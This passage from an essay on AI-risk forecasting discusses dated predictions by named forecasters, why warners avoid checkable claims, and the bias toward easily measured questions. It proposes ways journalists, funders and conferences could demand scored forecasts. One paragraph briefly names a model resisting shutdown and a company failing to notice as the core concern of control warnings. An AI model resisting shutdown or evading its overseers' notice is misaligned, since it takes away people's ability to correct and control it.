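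Kokotajlo and Erdil also made predictions for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. Erdil's forecasts are useful to both sides because they show how much progress someone who doubts an imminent explosion still expects. If AI can beat every game on Steam in 2027, someone warning of catastrophe can't fairly claim that this refutes Erdil.

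Joint answers like these take little effort, and they stop each side from saying after the event what the other had expected. The two debaters would still need to agree on who decides whether an AI is "more competent than any human expert".

### Why predictors decline

With so many tools available, most people who warn of catastrophe still don't use them, and some of their reasons are good.

One reason predictors avoid checkable claims is that people who give dates are blamed more for changing their minds. Someone who has never given a date can change position just as often without press coverage. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts later during 2025, and newspapers reported it. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead complained of "substantial errors" in the coverage. By April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland had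 moved their forecasts earlier again.

Another obstacle is the fear that one missed date will discredit the whole argument. A critic within the AI safety movement objected to the title of the scenario "AI 2027", saying it gave up credibility when 2027 came in return for a short-term gain, and that people who had not chosen the title would lose credibility too. One of the scenario's authors replied that they would probably have changed the title if the critic had complained in time, and had at one point favoured "What Superintelligence Looks Like". Others thought the title had won the scenario much of its audience.

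The authors' actual forecast was less definite than the title. A note they added to *AI 2027* in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been the single most likely year, while their medians were somewhat later. These invented figures show how different the two can be:

| Year of arrival | Chance |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 percent |
| 2027 | 20 percent |
| 2028 | 15 percent |
| 2029 | 10 percent |
| 2030 or later, or never | 45 percent |

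A forecaster might think 2027 is the most likely year but give it only a 20 percent chance, with the cumulative probability not reaching 50 percent until 2029. Putting "2027" on the cover will then probably make the forecaster look wrong. The critic was right about that danger, but it comes from omitting the odds, not from naming a year. A subtitle such as "the most likely year, at one chance in five" would have prevented most of the misunderstanding, though it would have made the story less appealing.

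Refusing to give dates didn't fully protect the critic either. Another participant pointed out that the critic had attacked forecasts of 2050 far more often than very early ones, and had joked about children not living to see kindergarten. Listeners could reasonably infer a date from this, and the critic had no chance to attach a probability to it.

Precision also brings little reward. A speaker who warns that "AI could kill us all" would not draw a larger audience by adding "with a probability of 12 percent by 2040". McCaslin and colleagues suggest that experts avoid forecasting sites because their time is valuable and the prizes, such as points on a website, mean nothing to their colleagues. Finally, some people are vague because they don't know, but they can still give a wide range or forecast a smaller event. Cotra's January list is a good model. It gave full loss of control a 0.5 percent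 chance and said that probably nothing too crazy would happen in 2026, so nobody can claim that an uneventful year proved it wrong.

### The pull of what is easy to measure

Checkable claims tend to be about things that somebody already counts. McCaslin and colleagues sorted the AI questions on existing platforms by subject. Nearly half were about how fast AI was advancing, 12 percent were about whether it behaves as intended, and 7 percent were about harm. Among the questions that came out of their interviews, 20 percent were about whether AI behaves as intended and another 20 percent were about harm.

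This can also bias the result. Cotra admitted choosing tasks partly because they were easy to specify. Such tasks are also easier for AI, since developers can train a model on a task when a computer can mark the answer. In software, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI could handle jobs about 20 times as long on tasks that are cheap and easy to check as on METR's standard tests. The author had expected a factor of about four. A list made up of such tasks will overstate AI's progress on work that is hard to mark.

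Kokotajlo and Lifland had based their forecasts on METR's measure of task length because it came with regular data. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), they acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in this method, including that nobody knows what task length would show that AI could replace a company's programmers. They then added two other measures.

The danger is greatest for warnings about control. The number of agents in an incident and the cost of the damage are easy to measure, but these warnings are really about whether a model would resist being switched off, or whether a company would notice, and no public statistic covers that. A forecaster can deal with this by pairing each easy question with a harder one that a named panel decides. It also helps to state in advance how much the easy result would change the main belief. Someone who writes "if AI beats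 every game on Steam, my estimate of catastrophe goes from 10 to 10.5 percent" has told readers that the result would be weak evidence.

### What journalists, funders and conferences could ask for

Most predictors will not do any of this unprompted, but they depend on people who could ask.

A journalist who hears a warning can ask by when it will come true, how likely that is, and what would show that the warning was wrong. Cotra's 50 percent figure would have caused much less confusion if its first readers had been told what it referred to. An editor can put the deadline in the newsroom calendar and call the speaker back on the day. Sceptics should get the same questions. Anyone who called the July break-in hype could say what an AI agent would have to do before 2028 to change their mind. When forecasters move their dates, reporters should print the old and new probabilities side by side,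 and say whether a year is the most likely one or the median.

Funders can pay for the tedious work of writing and grading questions. Building conditional trees took two dozen interviews and a team of question writers, and nobody currently pays for the time that independent grading takes. A foundation that supports work on AI risk could ask each applicant for five dated forecasts about events in the next two years, at least two of them about AI behaviour rather than ability. It should judge the forecasts by their average score rather than by how many come true, or applicants will predict only events that are almost certain to happen. It could also ask what result would lead the applicant to request less money.

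Conferences already bring opponents together. At the end of a panel, the chair can show three prepared questions and give everyone, including the audience, two minutes to write down a probability for each. The organisers can then publish the panellists' answers by name and open the next year's meeting with the results. Panellists can decline to take part, and the organisers can leave a blank next to their names.
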